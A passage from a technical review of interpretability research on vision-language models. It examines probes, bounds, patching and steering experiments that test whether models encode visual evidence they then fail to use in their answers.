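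Pasting the original pixels back outside the erased region, as Nebioglu and colleagues did, would remove most of the trace that editing left across the whole image in the existing copies. It would also help to make sham edits to the original photographs, such as redrawing a patch of wall while leaving the bicycle whole, so that both images in a pair have passed through the same software.

Rendered scenes avoid editing. A 3D program can draw the same bicycle with and without its handlebar, with the same light and camera position, much as Theodoridis and colleagues did with pedestrians in traffic scenes. The two pictures then differ only in the handlebar and its effects, such as its shadow. The researcher can also vary the size of the part, or turn the bicycle so that the frame hides the handlebar to test whether the model distinguishes a missing part from a hidden one. However, a model may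 process rendered images differently from photographs.

Photographs of objects that are really incomplete can help test whether a probe detects the missing part or only traces of editing. Luo and colleagues mention MVTec AD, an industrial inspection dataset that includes products with missing components, photographed under fixed studio conditions. These pictures are unedited, but they show manufactured products rather than everyday objects such as bicycles and kettles, and the complete and incomplete specimens are different objects. To get matched pictures of an everyday object, someone could photograph a bicycle from a tripod, remove the handlebar and photograph it again. A probe trained on rendered pairs and tested on such photographs would have no editing traces to exploit. If it still separated the images better than the model's own answers did, the case that the model has evidence it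 doesn't use would be much stronger.

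## What share of errors comes from each failure?

If a probe is more accurate than a model's own answers, some of the model's errors are use failures, but the comparison doesn't show how many. Veikherman and colleagues were the first to try to put bounds on the share of errors that comes from each failure. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, and estimate that use failures account for 84.4 percent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors (lower bound 77.5 percent) and 70.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's (lower bound 61.0 percent).

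### A share that nobody can observe

The target quantity is a conditional probability:

*μ* = P(evidence encoded | answer wrong)

If a model gives 100 wrong answers but had encoded enough evidence for the right answer in 80 of them, *μ* is 0.8. The other 20 errors are encoding failures.

No dataset labels which wrong answers a model gave despite having evidence for the right one, so researchers can't train a probe on this directly. Veikherman and colleagues instead train their probe on whether human annotators say that the object has the attribute. They estimate *μ* as the share of errors in which this probe detects evidence for the right answer. The estimate is too high if the probe often gives false positives, and too low if it often gives false negatives.

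### How VELens ranks the right word against its rivals

The photographs come from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset in which annotators marked each object's position and listed its attributes. A typical question asks for the colour of a traffic light and lists eleven options. Questions about material have fifteen options, and those about shape have five. LLaVA got 39.2 percent of the questions wrong.

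The probe, called VELens, applies the logit lens to the visual tokens that cover the object. At each layer, every such token ranks all the words in the vocabulary. Suppose the question is about a yellow car. VELens takes the best rank among four written forms of "yellow" (with or without a capital letter and a leading space) and compares it with the ranks of the other colour words:

*s* = (rival tokens ranked below "yellow") / (all rival tokens)

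Ten other colours with four forms each make 40 rivals. If "yellow" ranks above 38 of them, *s* is 0.95. VELens averages *s* over the visual tokens on the car, which gives one number per layer. A logistic regression then predicts from these numbers whether there is evidence for "yellow". A second probe checks for evidence of the car itself, and the combined result is positive only if both probes are positive.

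The attribute probes separate true attributes from false ones well. On LLaVA, their AUROC was 0.97 for colour and material and 0.91 for shape. On Qwen, it was 0.94 for colour and material and 0.87 for shape. Shape is probably harder because a small patch of a table can show that the table is red or wooden, but not that it is round.

The design also limits how much the probe can learn from its labels, because its regression takes only one number per layer rather than the full hidden states. A single regression shared by all eleven colours can't learn anything specific to "yellow" but still reached 0.95 on LLaVA. Sharing one regression across shapes lowered the figure from 0.91 to 0.84, so the shape probe depends more on training on individual words.

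### From detections to bounds

Let *q* be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence for the right answer. Some of these are use failures that the probe misses, and the rest are encoding failures where it correctly finds nothing. If the probe misses a share *m* of the use failures and finds nothing in a share *n* of the encoding failures, then

*q* = *mμ* + *n*(1 − *μ*)

The term *mμ* can't be negative, so *q* is at least *n*(1 − *μ*). Rearranging gives

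*μ* ≥ 1 − *q*/*n*

Nobody knows *n*, because nobody knows which errors are encoding failures. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with a rate they can measure. They add noise to the object, which weakens the evidence but should leave the right answer unchanged, and run the probe again on the same errors. Call the share without detected evidence *q*₋. If *n* is at least as large as *q*₋, then

*μ* ≥ 1 − *q*/*q*₋

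The upper bound is derived the same way. Let *p* be the share of errors in which the probe finds evidence, and *p*₊ the share after blurring everything except the object, which should make the evidence easier to find. If the probe detects evidence in at least a share *p*₊ of the true use failures, then *p* ≥ *p*₊*μ*, so *μ* ≤ *p*/*p*₊. The paper calls the two conditions together the probe-dominance assumption.

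The size of the noise's effect can be calculated from the published figures. For LLaVA, *q* is 15.6 percent, so a lower bound of 77.5 percent requires *q*₋ to be 0.156/0.225, or about 69 percent. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 77 percent. The upper bound is much less informative. It is about 95 percent for LLaVA, because blurring the surroundings raised the model's detection rate only to 88.8 percent.

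### What the noise has to stand in for

For LLaVA, the lower bound holds only if the probe wrongly detects evidence in at most 31 percent of true encoding failures. Veikherman and colleagues argue that this is conservative because the noise leaves the object recognisable, so some of the noisy images must still contain evidence. The probe should detect evidence less often when it is truly missing than it does in these images.

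There is good reason to doubt this. The published noise level of 30 percent is stronger than it sounds. It multiplies each pixel value by 0.84 and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.55, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. On a mid-grey object, over a third of the values would end up at 0 or 1. A probe trained on clean photographs may find nothing in such a picture just because the picture is so unfamiliar. True encoding failures, however, happen in clean photographs. If the encoder loses the exact colour of a distant car, its visual tokens may still favour several pale colours, including the right one, and the probe may then detect evidence of the right colour.

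The lower bound also depends on the noise level. Without any noise, *q*₋ equals *q* and the lower bound is zero. At 90 percent noise, the probe found nothing in 89.6 percent of LLaVA's errors, which would raise the lower bound to about 83 percent. Veikherman and colleagues used separate validation images to choose 30 percent, a level that visibly corrupts the object without changing the right answer. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't ensure that the probe behaves the same on noisy objects as on objects the model failed to encode.

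The next table replaces the assumption with a range of possible error rates for the probe. Each entry is 1 − *q*/*n*, where *n* is one minus the rate in the first column.

| Encoding failures in which the probe wrongly reports evidence | Lowest share of use failures, LLaVA (%) | Lowest share of use failures, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed (31% for LLaVA, 23% for Qwen) | 77.5 | 61.0 |
| 40% | 74.0 | 50.0 |
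| 50% | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| 60% | 61.0 | 25.0 |
| 70% | 48.0 | 0.0 |

The claim that most errors are use failures is therefore fairly robust for LLaVA, since it would be overturned only if the probe were wrong about more than two-thirds of the encoding failures. For Qwen, it would be overturned if the probe were wrong about 40 percent of them.

### Does the probe also find evidence for the wrong answer?

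A detection means that the right word scores well at the visual tokens, but the model's wrong answer may score higher there. Suppose the model calls the yellow car white, and all four forms of "white" score above "yellow" at the visual tokens while every other colour scores below it. "Yellow" beats 36 of its 40 rivals, so *s* is 0.9.

Veikherman and colleagues don't report how often the probe finds evidence for the model's wrong answers. They could test this by running it on the same errors with "white" in place of "yellow". If it found evidence for both colours about equally often, the visual tokens would not clearly indicate either one, and the model would not have answered against clear evidence. The probe's high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because the false attributes it was tested on are probably easier to reject than the ones a VLM picks. The test would also provide a rough check on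 the 31 percent figure.

They also don't report how often the probe finds evidence when the model is right. If the rate were 99 percent for right answers, missing evidence would help explain the errors. If it were about 84 percent, as it is for LLaVA's wrong answers, knowing whether the probe finds evidence would barely help predict which answers are wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues made this comparison for pictures that conflict with expectations and found almost no difference.

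Visual tokens can lead a model to report an object that isn't there. In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a picture of a fruit stand in which a VLM reported nonexistent apples and oranges. The logit lens read three of the visual tokens as "apple" and "orange". Setting those three tokens to zero removed both fruits from the description, and the kiwis that were in the picture appeared instead. The researchers then collected 200 photographs that reliably produced invented objects. For each invented object, they zeroed the five visual tokens that its word attended to most, and about 74 percent of the invented objects disappeared.

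Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80 percent of the invented objects but only 10 percent of the real ones, so the effect isn't just general damage to the picture. The comparison is a little unfair because a large real object covers many more than eight tokens, and the real objects that vanished tended to be small or near the edge. Still, an object that disappears when a handful of visual tokens are zeroed probably didn't come from a language prior alone.

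A loose criterion also makes it easy to find evidence for the right answer. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports that at 95.8 percent of the steps where the model named an invented object, at least one object that was in the picture appeared among its top 500 next words. A test that looked only for real objects would have found apparent evidence for the right answer at nearly all of these steps, even though the invented objects had higher scores.

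### When the annotators' word isn't the obvious one

Some of the errors may be disagreements about words. To keep the lists short, Veikherman and colleagues merged the annotators' labels, so that beige, cream and ivory count as white, brick counts as stone, and octagonal counts as triangular. So a model that calls a beige sofa brown is marked wrong. A model asked about the shape of an octagonal sign must choose among round, square, curved, triangular and curly, and only "triangular" is correct.

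The probe learns these labels in training, but nobody told the VLM about them, as with the dog breeds in Chandhok and colleagues' study. Each such case would count as a use failure, although the model may have encoded the octagon and reported it as well as the list allowed. Asking people to choose from the same lists would show how many errors are of this kind.

### What extra attention to the object changed

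Veikherman and colleagues also tested their diagnosis by making the model attend more to the object. More attention to the car should help if the model has encoded the car's colour but doesn't use it, and should do little if it never encoded the colour. At every layer and attention head, they added 2 to the attention scores from the text tokens to the object's visual tokens. This multiplies the weight of those tokens by *e*², or about 7.4, before the softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one.

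The intervention corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of those where it hadn't. It also turned 4.7 percent of the originally correct answers into wrong ones.

The difference shows that the probe's result predicts something about the model's behavior, which the probe's accuracy on annotators' labels can't show. It is weaker evidence of how the errors divide between the two failures. In the 12 percent, the probe may have missed the evidence, or the model may have reached the right answer by chance, since a model that switches at random from one wrong shape to another option is right one time in four. Three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence also remained after the intervention. In those cases, something that attention can't offset may have outweighed the evidence, or the evidence may never have been sufficient. The intervention requires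 the object's location, so it serves here as a diagnostic test, not a ready-made fix.

### From the colour of a car to a missing lamp

Every question in this study is about a visible attribute of an object in the photograph, and the probe gets the object's position from the annotators. The model's errors are all wrong attributes rather than invented objects, so the figure of 84.4 percent can't be applied to object hallucination.

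In an appendix, Veikherman and colleagues outline how VELens could handle a question such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?" It would score the word "bicycle" over the whole picture and learn from photographs with and without bicycles. When there is no bicycle, the probe would then have to treat low scores throughout the picture as evidence for "no".

Mazor's condition for inferring an absence applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lamp score exceeds a threshold in 10 percent of rooms without a lamp and 95 percent of rooms with a floor lamp. A score below the threshold is 18 times as likely in a room without a lamp as in one with a floor lamp (90 percent against 5). If the score exceeds the threshold in only 40 percent of rooms with a small lamp in a dark corner, the ratio for those rooms is 1.5 (90 percent against 60). The probe would therefore need to measure how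 visible a lamp would have been in that room.

The method for the lower bound would also fail, because an absent lamp has no region to add noise to. Adding noise to the whole picture would probably push "lamp" further down the ranking, and the probe would report absence more often, so *q*₋ would be smaller than *q* and 1 − *q*/*q*₋ would be negative. A usable version would need a change to the picture that makes it harder to tell whether there is a lamp, such as darkening the corner, and a probe that doesn't mistake a dark corner for an empty one.

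### A bias that can pass for encoded evidence

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) sorted errors about absent objects, using the adversarial version of POPE. The study applied the logit lens to the last position of the prompt for 200 errors from each of three models. It counted the right answer as encoded if it was the top word in at least one of a range of middle layers. This was true of 74.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5 percent of InternVL3-8B's.

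The results differ sharply by type of error. When a model wrongly said "no", its middle layers ranked "yes" first in 95 to 100 percent of cases. When it wrongly said "yes", as in the lamp example, they ranked "no" first in under 5 percent, although the paper's category counts imply 43 percent for Qwen and 14 percent for InternVL3. Middle layers that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same pattern, because they would seem to encode the right answer whenever it is "yes". LLaVA wrongly said "no" in 148 of the 200 cases (74 percent), almost exactly the share of its errors in which the right answer counted as encoded.

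Zhang sorts the errors into three categories. An error counts as "prior-override" if the wrong answer matches the answer the model tends to give, whether or not the right answer appeared in the middle layers. The remaining errors are "encoded-but-disconnected" if the right answer appeared in the middle layers and "perception failure" if it didn't.

| Model | Usual lean | Perception failure (%) | Encoded but disconnected (%) | Prior-override (%) |
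|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | 0 | 74 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 12 | 9 | 79 |
| InternVL3-8B | no | 50 | 8 | 42 |

These shares depend largely on whether the model is assumed to lean towards "yes" or "no". Zhang treats LLaVA as leaning towards "yes", but most of its errors in this sample were wrong "no" answers. If it were treated as leaning towards "no", the same measurements would give about 26 percent perception failures, almost no disconnected evidence and 74 percent prior-override. We can therefore learn little from the table about how often LLaVA has encoded the evidence.

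### Errors on questions that need knowledge

A question can also require a fact that isn't in the picture, such as where an insect lives. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, use a decision tree to sort errors on such questions. They tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on nearly 7,000 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They had first removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image.

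The tree uses the model's answers, not its hidden states. The model is first asked whether the picture shows, say, a pale tussock moth, and then whether it shows each of three other insects. Unless it answers "yes" to the right name and "no" to the other three, the label is "unknown entity". If it passes, the next step is to check its answer to the original question. If that answer is wrong, the model is asked again with the moth's name in the question. The label is "unrecallable fact" if the new answer is right and "unknown fact" if it is still wrong.

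| Outcome, as a share of all questions | Plants and animals (%) | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4 to 26.4 | 9.2 to 22.7 |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0 to 21.3 | 14.4 to 21.0 |
| Unknown fact | 50.7 to 63.8 | 36.8 to 37.7 |

The ranges cover the four models. The best model correctly answered 20.8 percent of the questions about plants and animals and 34.9 percent of the other questions, so "unknown entity" can account for at most about 35 percent of any model's errors. In most errors, the model had passed the recognition check.

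This doesn't make them failures of use in the sense of the lamp question, because a model that recognises the moth but hasn't learned where it lives has left no visual evidence unused. "Unrecallable fact" is the closest match, because the model can recognise the moth and has learned the fact, but doesn't connect the two when it has to start from the picture. An "unknown entity" isn't always an encoding failure either. A model with a strong bias towards "yes" would accept the wrong names too and fail the check, however well it had encoded the moth. Vo and colleagues warn that their labels describe behaviour under these tests, not causes, and that a model can pass the check with a representation too coarse for the question that follows.

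*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which shares an author with the VELens study, divides the errors of text-only models in a similar way. It attributes more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's factual errors to facts the model has encoded but fails to recall. In Vo and colleagues' much smaller models, facts the model didn't know were more common than facts it knew but couldn't recall.

The share of the tree's fifth outcome, "visual-evidence failure", doesn't show how often it occurs naturally, because Vo and colleagues chose the number of cases. They blurred and otherwise degraded pictures until the model stopped recognising the entity, then kept as many of these cases as there were unknown entities. Their probes could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly from the visual tokens, but they may only have detected the degradation, since the pictures of unknown entities were not degraded.

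They also trained probes to predict the outcome before the model answered, then had GPT-5 supply help to match the prediction, such as a repaired picture, the entity's name or relevant facts. This raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. Most of the gain usually came from the "unknown fact" branch, where GPT-5 provided the facts. Giving the same help on every question would show how much the probes' sorting contributed.

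### Why the shares can't be pooled

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B invented in captions of 500 photographs. They masked the patches that the model attended to most when it named the object, then generated the caption again. If the object disappeared, they attributed it to an ambiguous region, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl. If it stayed, they attributed it to a prior. They attributed about two-thirds of the invented objects to ambiguous regions and the rest to priors.

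*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, classifies 66 percent of failures on images as perception errors. The language model Claude Opus 5 assigned the categories after reading the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Those texts can show that a model misreported the scene, but not whether its visual tokens contained the right information. Many of these "perception" errors could therefore be failures to use information that the tokens did contain.

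| Study | Errors it sorts | What decides the category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | Wrong colour, material or shape of a visible object | Probe at the visual tokens | 70 to 84% use failures |
| Zhang | Wrong yes/no answers about objects | Middle layers at the last position, and the direction of the answer | 0 to 50% perception failures |
| Wang and colleagues | Invented objects in captions | Whether masking patches removes the object | About 2 to 1, ambiguous region against prior |
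| Vo and colleagues | Wrong facts about a pictured entity | Follow-up questions | At most about 35% fail the recognition check |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Failures of intuitive visual reasoning on images | A language model's reading of the answer | 66% perception errors |

An average of these results would be meaningless, because different methods can put the same error in different categories. Suppose a model has encoded the absence of a lamp but answers "yes" because a prior favours it. With a good probe at the visual tokens, the error would count as a use failure. Under Zhang's rule, the category would depend on whether the model usually leans towards "yes" or "no". A language model reading the answer would probably label it a perception error.

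Even with a single definition, the share depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose 90 percent of a model's errors on large objects are use failures, but only 20 percent of its errors on tiny objects are. If a test produces 100 errors on large objects and 100 on tiny ones, use failures make up 55 percent of the errors. If another test of the same model produces 100 errors on large objects and 900 on tiny ones, use failures make up 27 percent.

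## Does the encoded evidence drive the answer, and what beats it?

Even if a probe recovered the right answer every time a model made an error, the model's answers might not depend on the information the probe uses. Suppose the final hidden state has only two entries. The first is +1 in rooms with a lamp and −1 in rooms without one, and the second is always +1. If the output rows for "yes" and "no" differ only in the second entry, so that *u* − *v* = (0, 1), the margin is +1 for every room. The model then always answers "yes", even though a probe on the first entry would be right every time.

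An intervention can expose this. Adding a vector *w* with strength α to the final state changes the margin by

α (*u* − *v*) · *w*

In the example, the probe's direction is *w* = (1, 0), so the change is zero however large α is. The evidence is readable but has no effect on the answer.

*RepProbe* (2026) reports a possible real case in video models that count repeated actions such as push-ups. A linear probe recovers the count from the final-layer state more accurately than the model reports it. *RepProbe* argues that the count is therefore available to the output matrix, which is also a linear map applied to that state, but the probe shows only that a different matrix could read it. When the comparison is limited to the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL settles on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen". *RepProbe* attributes this to a number prior, because the models produce numbers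 more often if they are common in text (a correlation of 0.41). But "two" is far more common in text than "fifteen", so frequency alone can't explain these preferences. A preference for one number whatever the video shows could also be a response bias.

### Deleting what a probe reads

Interventions can mislead too, because a network may store the same information in several places. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer would be right. On POPE's adversarial questions, the probes' AUROC was 0.96 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.97 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.74 for PaliGemma-3B.

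They then set the most predictive neurons to zero. In LLaVA, zeroing the top five in a late layer lowered accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5 to 52.5 percent, a difference of four answers. In PaliGemma, zeroing the top ten lowered accuracy by less than one point. Qwen2-VL's accuracy didn't fall even when they zeroed 2,000 randomly chosen neurons out of the 3,584 in the layer they tested.

The models may not use the information the probes detected, or they may have spare copies of it. Mann and colleagues favour the second explanation. A small effect from a small deletion is therefore hard to interpret, including the modest effect of zeroing LLaVA-1.5's mismatch neurons.

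### Blue strawberries

To show that a prior beats visual evidence, researchers need pictures in which the two disagree. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, made such pictures by recolouring 575 objects that have a typical colour, for example turning a red strawberry blue. They asked three models "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?"

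| Model | "This", ordinary picture (%) | "This", altered picture (%) | "Most", ordinary picture (%) | "Most", altered picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models usually answered with the colour in the picture, even when the question was about strawberries in general. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture (a "this" question), changing its colour lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 4.2 points. The models also gave wrong answers for 13 to 18 percent of ordinary pictures, where the prior supports the right answer, so the prior can't explain most of the errors on "this" questions. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that these errors were mainly disagreements about similar hues, such as gold and orange.

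They could also change which source the model relied on. They subtracted the average hidden state for "most" questions from the average for "this" questions, and added the difference at the last position over several consecutive layers. Among answers that didn't already match the target, this switched 90 to 94 percent from the usual colour to the pictured one. Switching the other way worked in 46 to 57 percent of cases. The pictured colour must have been available to the model in most of the cases that switched, because the added vector averages over objects of many colours and can't supply "blue" for a particular strawberry.

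### The arbitration study

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models of up to 72 billion parameters on 493 of these colour-altered pictures. They conclude that the models encode the blue of a blue banana equally well whether they answer "blue" or "yellow", and that failures arise when the two answers compete.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that their results contradict an earlier claim of a "perceptual blind spot" in Qwen2-VL, which they attribute to Golovanevsky and colleagues. The main text of the latter group's paper, *Pixels Versus Priors*, makes no such claim, and Qwen2-VL was the most accurate of its three models on "this" questions about altered colours. The two papers differ more clearly in emphasis. Golovanevsky and colleagues stress that pictures usually override priors, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues concentrate on the cases where priors override the picture.

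At every layer, the study applies the logit lens to the last position and compares the highest score among six written forms of the pictured colour with the highest among six forms of the usual colour. The crossover is the first layer where the pictured colour moves ahead and stays ahead. On average, this happened 36 percent of the way through DeepSeek-Janus-Pro and 71 percent of the way through Qwen2-VL-7B. An early crossover didn't guarantee a good result. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60 percent and ended with the pictured colour ahead in 96 percent of cases, while InternVL2-8B crossed over at 66 percent and ended with it ahead in only 58 percent.

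To measure encoding strength, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the altered picture and on the ordinary one, and computed the distance between the two hidden states before the crossover:

encoding strength = ‖*h*(altered) − *h*(ordinary)‖

The third column of the table is the ratio of the average strength in cases where the pictured colour won to the average in cases where the usual colour won. The last two columns come from a patching experiment with 100 pictures per model.

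| Model | Usual colour won (of 493) | Encoding strength, picture won ÷ prior won | Answers flipped, all tokens patched (%) | Answers flipped, image tokens patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 59 | 1.01 | 82 | 83 |
| LLaVA-Next | 136 | 1.02 | 60 | 58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33 | 1.20 | 78 | 77 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 22 | 1.00 | 68 | 67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 137 | 1.02 | 82 | 57 |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 1.09 | not run | not run |
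| InternVL2-8B | 212 | 0.96 | 63 | 51 |
| InternVL2-26B | 82 | 0.99 | 72 | 72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56 | 0.81 | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39 | 0.96 | 84 | 84 |

Most ratios are close to 1, which is evidence against the idea that the models don't register the altered colour when they answer from the prior. The evidence is weaker for models with few failures. LLaVA-1.5-7B had only 33, and its encoding was significantly weaker in those cases. In the 13-billion-parameter version, encoding was stronger in the failures.

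A distance also doesn't show what changed, since the hidden state could move just as far if the model registered an odd texture but not the colour. The study therefore adds linear probes, which reached an AUROC of at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through each of the seven smaller models. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test, which suggests that theirs separated altered pictures from ordinary ones, not blue from other colours. If so, the probes could have relied on traces of the recolouring, like the probe that detected edited photographs in MissingBench-Verified.

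### When a "failure" is not a wrong answer

The study counts a failure whenever the usual colour scores higher than the pictured one at the last position of the prompt, even if the model then answers correctly. By this measure, InternVL2-8B failed on 43 percent of all 493 pictures. On the 293 pictures later used to test steering, it answered 83.6 percent correctly before any steering. If those 293 pictures are typical, more than half of its "failures" came with a correct answer.

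One reason may be that the model doesn't begin its answer with a colour. In InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next, the pictured colour ranked between 69th and 559th among all the words the model could produce next. The model was about to produce another word, perhaps the "The" in "The banana is blue", and the colours' scores at that point may differ from their scores a few words later.

The definition also affects the study's best-known correlation. Across the seven smaller models, the average gap between the two colours' final scores predicted the success rate with a rank correlation of 0.847, while encoding strength had a correlation of 0.198. But a success is by definition a case where the gap is positive, so models with a larger average gap will usually succeed more often. The correlation doesn't show what produces the gap, and with only seven models, the low correlation for encoding strength is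 also imprecise.

### What the patching shows

In the patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the ordinary yellow banana and copied its hidden states into the run on the blue banana, at one layer before the crossover. Copying the states at every position flipped 60 to 84 percent of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one. Copying only the last position's states flipped 0 to 1 percent, and copying only the text tokens' states flipped 0 to 2 percent.

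When every position is replaced, the later layers continue as if the model had been shown a yellow banana, so "yellow" is the right answer for the content they receive. The flips show that the answer depends on the image content in those states, especially at the image tokens, but they don't show that a prior beat the evidence in cases where the unpatched model already called a blue banana "yellow", since those cases can't contribute a flip.

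Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also note that none of the 900 patched runs switched from the usual colour to the pictured one, and they take this as a sign that the effect works in only one direction. That result is unsurprising, because the copied states come from a picture that contains no blue.

The null results for the last position also need careful interpretation. After the patched layer, the last position and the text tokens can still collect information from the untouched image tokens, so the remaining layers can restore "blue". Golovanevsky and colleagues changed most colour answers by steering only the last position, but over several layers and mostly later in the network. Interventions at the last position can therefore work in VLMs if they come late enough or span enough layers.

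A more direct test would start from the questions the model got wrong. Researchers could keep the visual tokens of the blue banana and weaken the prior, for example by asking about "the object" instead of "the banana". If the model then answered "blue", the tokens would have contained enough evidence for the right answer, and the word "banana" would be the likely reason it had said "yellow".

### Steering towards the picture

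Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also steered three of the models in two ways. First, they subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary pictures from the average for altered ones and added the difference at every token position. Second, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They strengthened 50 features that were more active for altered pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for ordinary ones.

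| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Gain from average difference (points) | Answers fixed / broken | Gain from autoencoder (points) | Answers fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0 | 1.4 | 6 / 2 | 2.0 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6 | 3.4 | 16 / 6 | 3.8 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | 3.4 | 11 / 1 | 2.0 | 8 / 2 |

These gains amount to a net four to eleven pictures out of 293, at the best of five layers tested for each model, and most of the errors remained. The gains came from steering early layers, while steering at InternVL2's crossover layer added at most 0.3 points. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that steering has to act before the competition between the answers develops. But strengthening a weak visual signal early on could produce the same pattern, so the gains can't be used to tell the two failures apart.

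A blue banana also differs from a missing lamp because the blue is visible in the image, like the meadow under the dog. Even a conclusive result about altered colours would therefore not show whether models encode absences equally well.

### Steering a count

Steering produced a much larger gain in a study of counting, mainly because the researchers chose the direction using the right answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) showed four models synthetic pictures of one to nine objects on a white background. Several kinds of probe on the last text position recovered the true count with F1 scores above 80 percent, and almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes could read the true count in earlier layers than the count the model would give.

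The objects were all the same size and none overlapped, so their number closely tracked how much of the white background they covered. A probe trained on labelled examples could learn to convert covered area into a number, even if the VLM had never learned to do so.

To test whether the readable count affects the answer, El-Shangiti and colleagues steered InternVL2-1B with

*d* = (*w*ₜ − *w*ₐ) / ‖*w*ₜ − *w*ₐ‖

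Here *w*ₜ is the probe's weight vector for the true count and *w*ₐ is its vector for the count the model gave. On pictures whose objects varied in colour and shape, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent. On two other sets it rose by 6 to 8 points. Random directions didn't improve accuracy.

This shows that the probe's directions can influence the answer. It doesn't show that the model had the right count, because the vector supplies that count. If a picture has seven objects and the model answers "five", the researchers push it away from "five" and towards "seven". The same push might work on a model that had encoded nothing about the picture. Pushing towards a randomly chosen wrong number would be a better control. If "three" were as easy to produce as "seven", the steering result wouldn't be evidence that the model had encoded seven.

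El-Shangiti and colleagues' other method uses a probe to predict when the model's answer is wrong. The model is then told that its first answer was "definitely wrong", without being given the count, and tries again. This raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy on the pictures of varied objects from 34.6 to 50.2 percent. Retrying an equal number of randomly chosen pictures raised it to 45.7 percent, so most of the gain came from asking again. The average gain across models and datasets was 5.3 points.

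A successful second try is better evidence of a use failure than the steering result, since the model works from the same picture. However, a model with only a rough estimate of the number could also succeed on a second try, because "five" and "seven" are obvious guesses once it is told that "six" is wrong.

### Two pathways for objects that aren't there

Absent objects are the subject of Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They ran five VLMs on 1,000 of POPE's adversarial questions and then repeated each run with enough noise on the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. In the noisy run, they restored one component at a time, either the attention step or the feed-forward network of one layer, to its state in the clean run. The component's effect is

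effect = Δ(restored) − Δ(noisy)

where Δ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Components with a larger effect when the model is right form the "grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect when it hallucinates form the "hallucination pathway". Depending on the model, 26 to 48 components differed enough to be included.

Restoring a grounding component favoured the right answer on average when the model had answered correctly, and the same components favoured the wrong answer when it had hallucinated. Liu and colleagues call this a polarity flip, but much of it follows from the method. When a model hallucinates a lamp, its clean run ends in "yes", so restoring any component that helps produce that answer will lower the score of "no". A component that only passes on what the picture contributes would show the flip and count as grounding.

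Liu and colleagues infer that visual evidence isn't missing or weak in these cases, and that the grounding components have come to follow the model's non-visual output. Their experiment suggests instead that the picture itself, compared with noise, pushed the model towards the hallucinated object. The noise affects only the visual tokens and the question stays the same, so a prior based on the words alone is present in both runs and should largely cancel out. What a restored component adds must therefore depend on the clean picture. The experiment can't show whether the cause lies in the encoder or the decoder, and the same is true of the low scores on POPE's adversarial set.

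### Less hallucination, or fewer "yes" answers?

To test the hallucination pathway, Liu and colleagues multiplied the outputs of its components by 0.25 or 0.5. For LLaVA-1.6 they weakened only the ten strongest components, because weakening all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points. On 400 new questions, the share of absent objects that the models reported fell by 40 to 76 percent, while overall accuracy fell by at most two points.

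They don't report how the main intervention changed answers about objects that were present. If half the questions have the answer "yes", as in POPE, this can be calculated from the other figures:

correct "yes" rate = 2 × accuracy − 1 + hallucination rate

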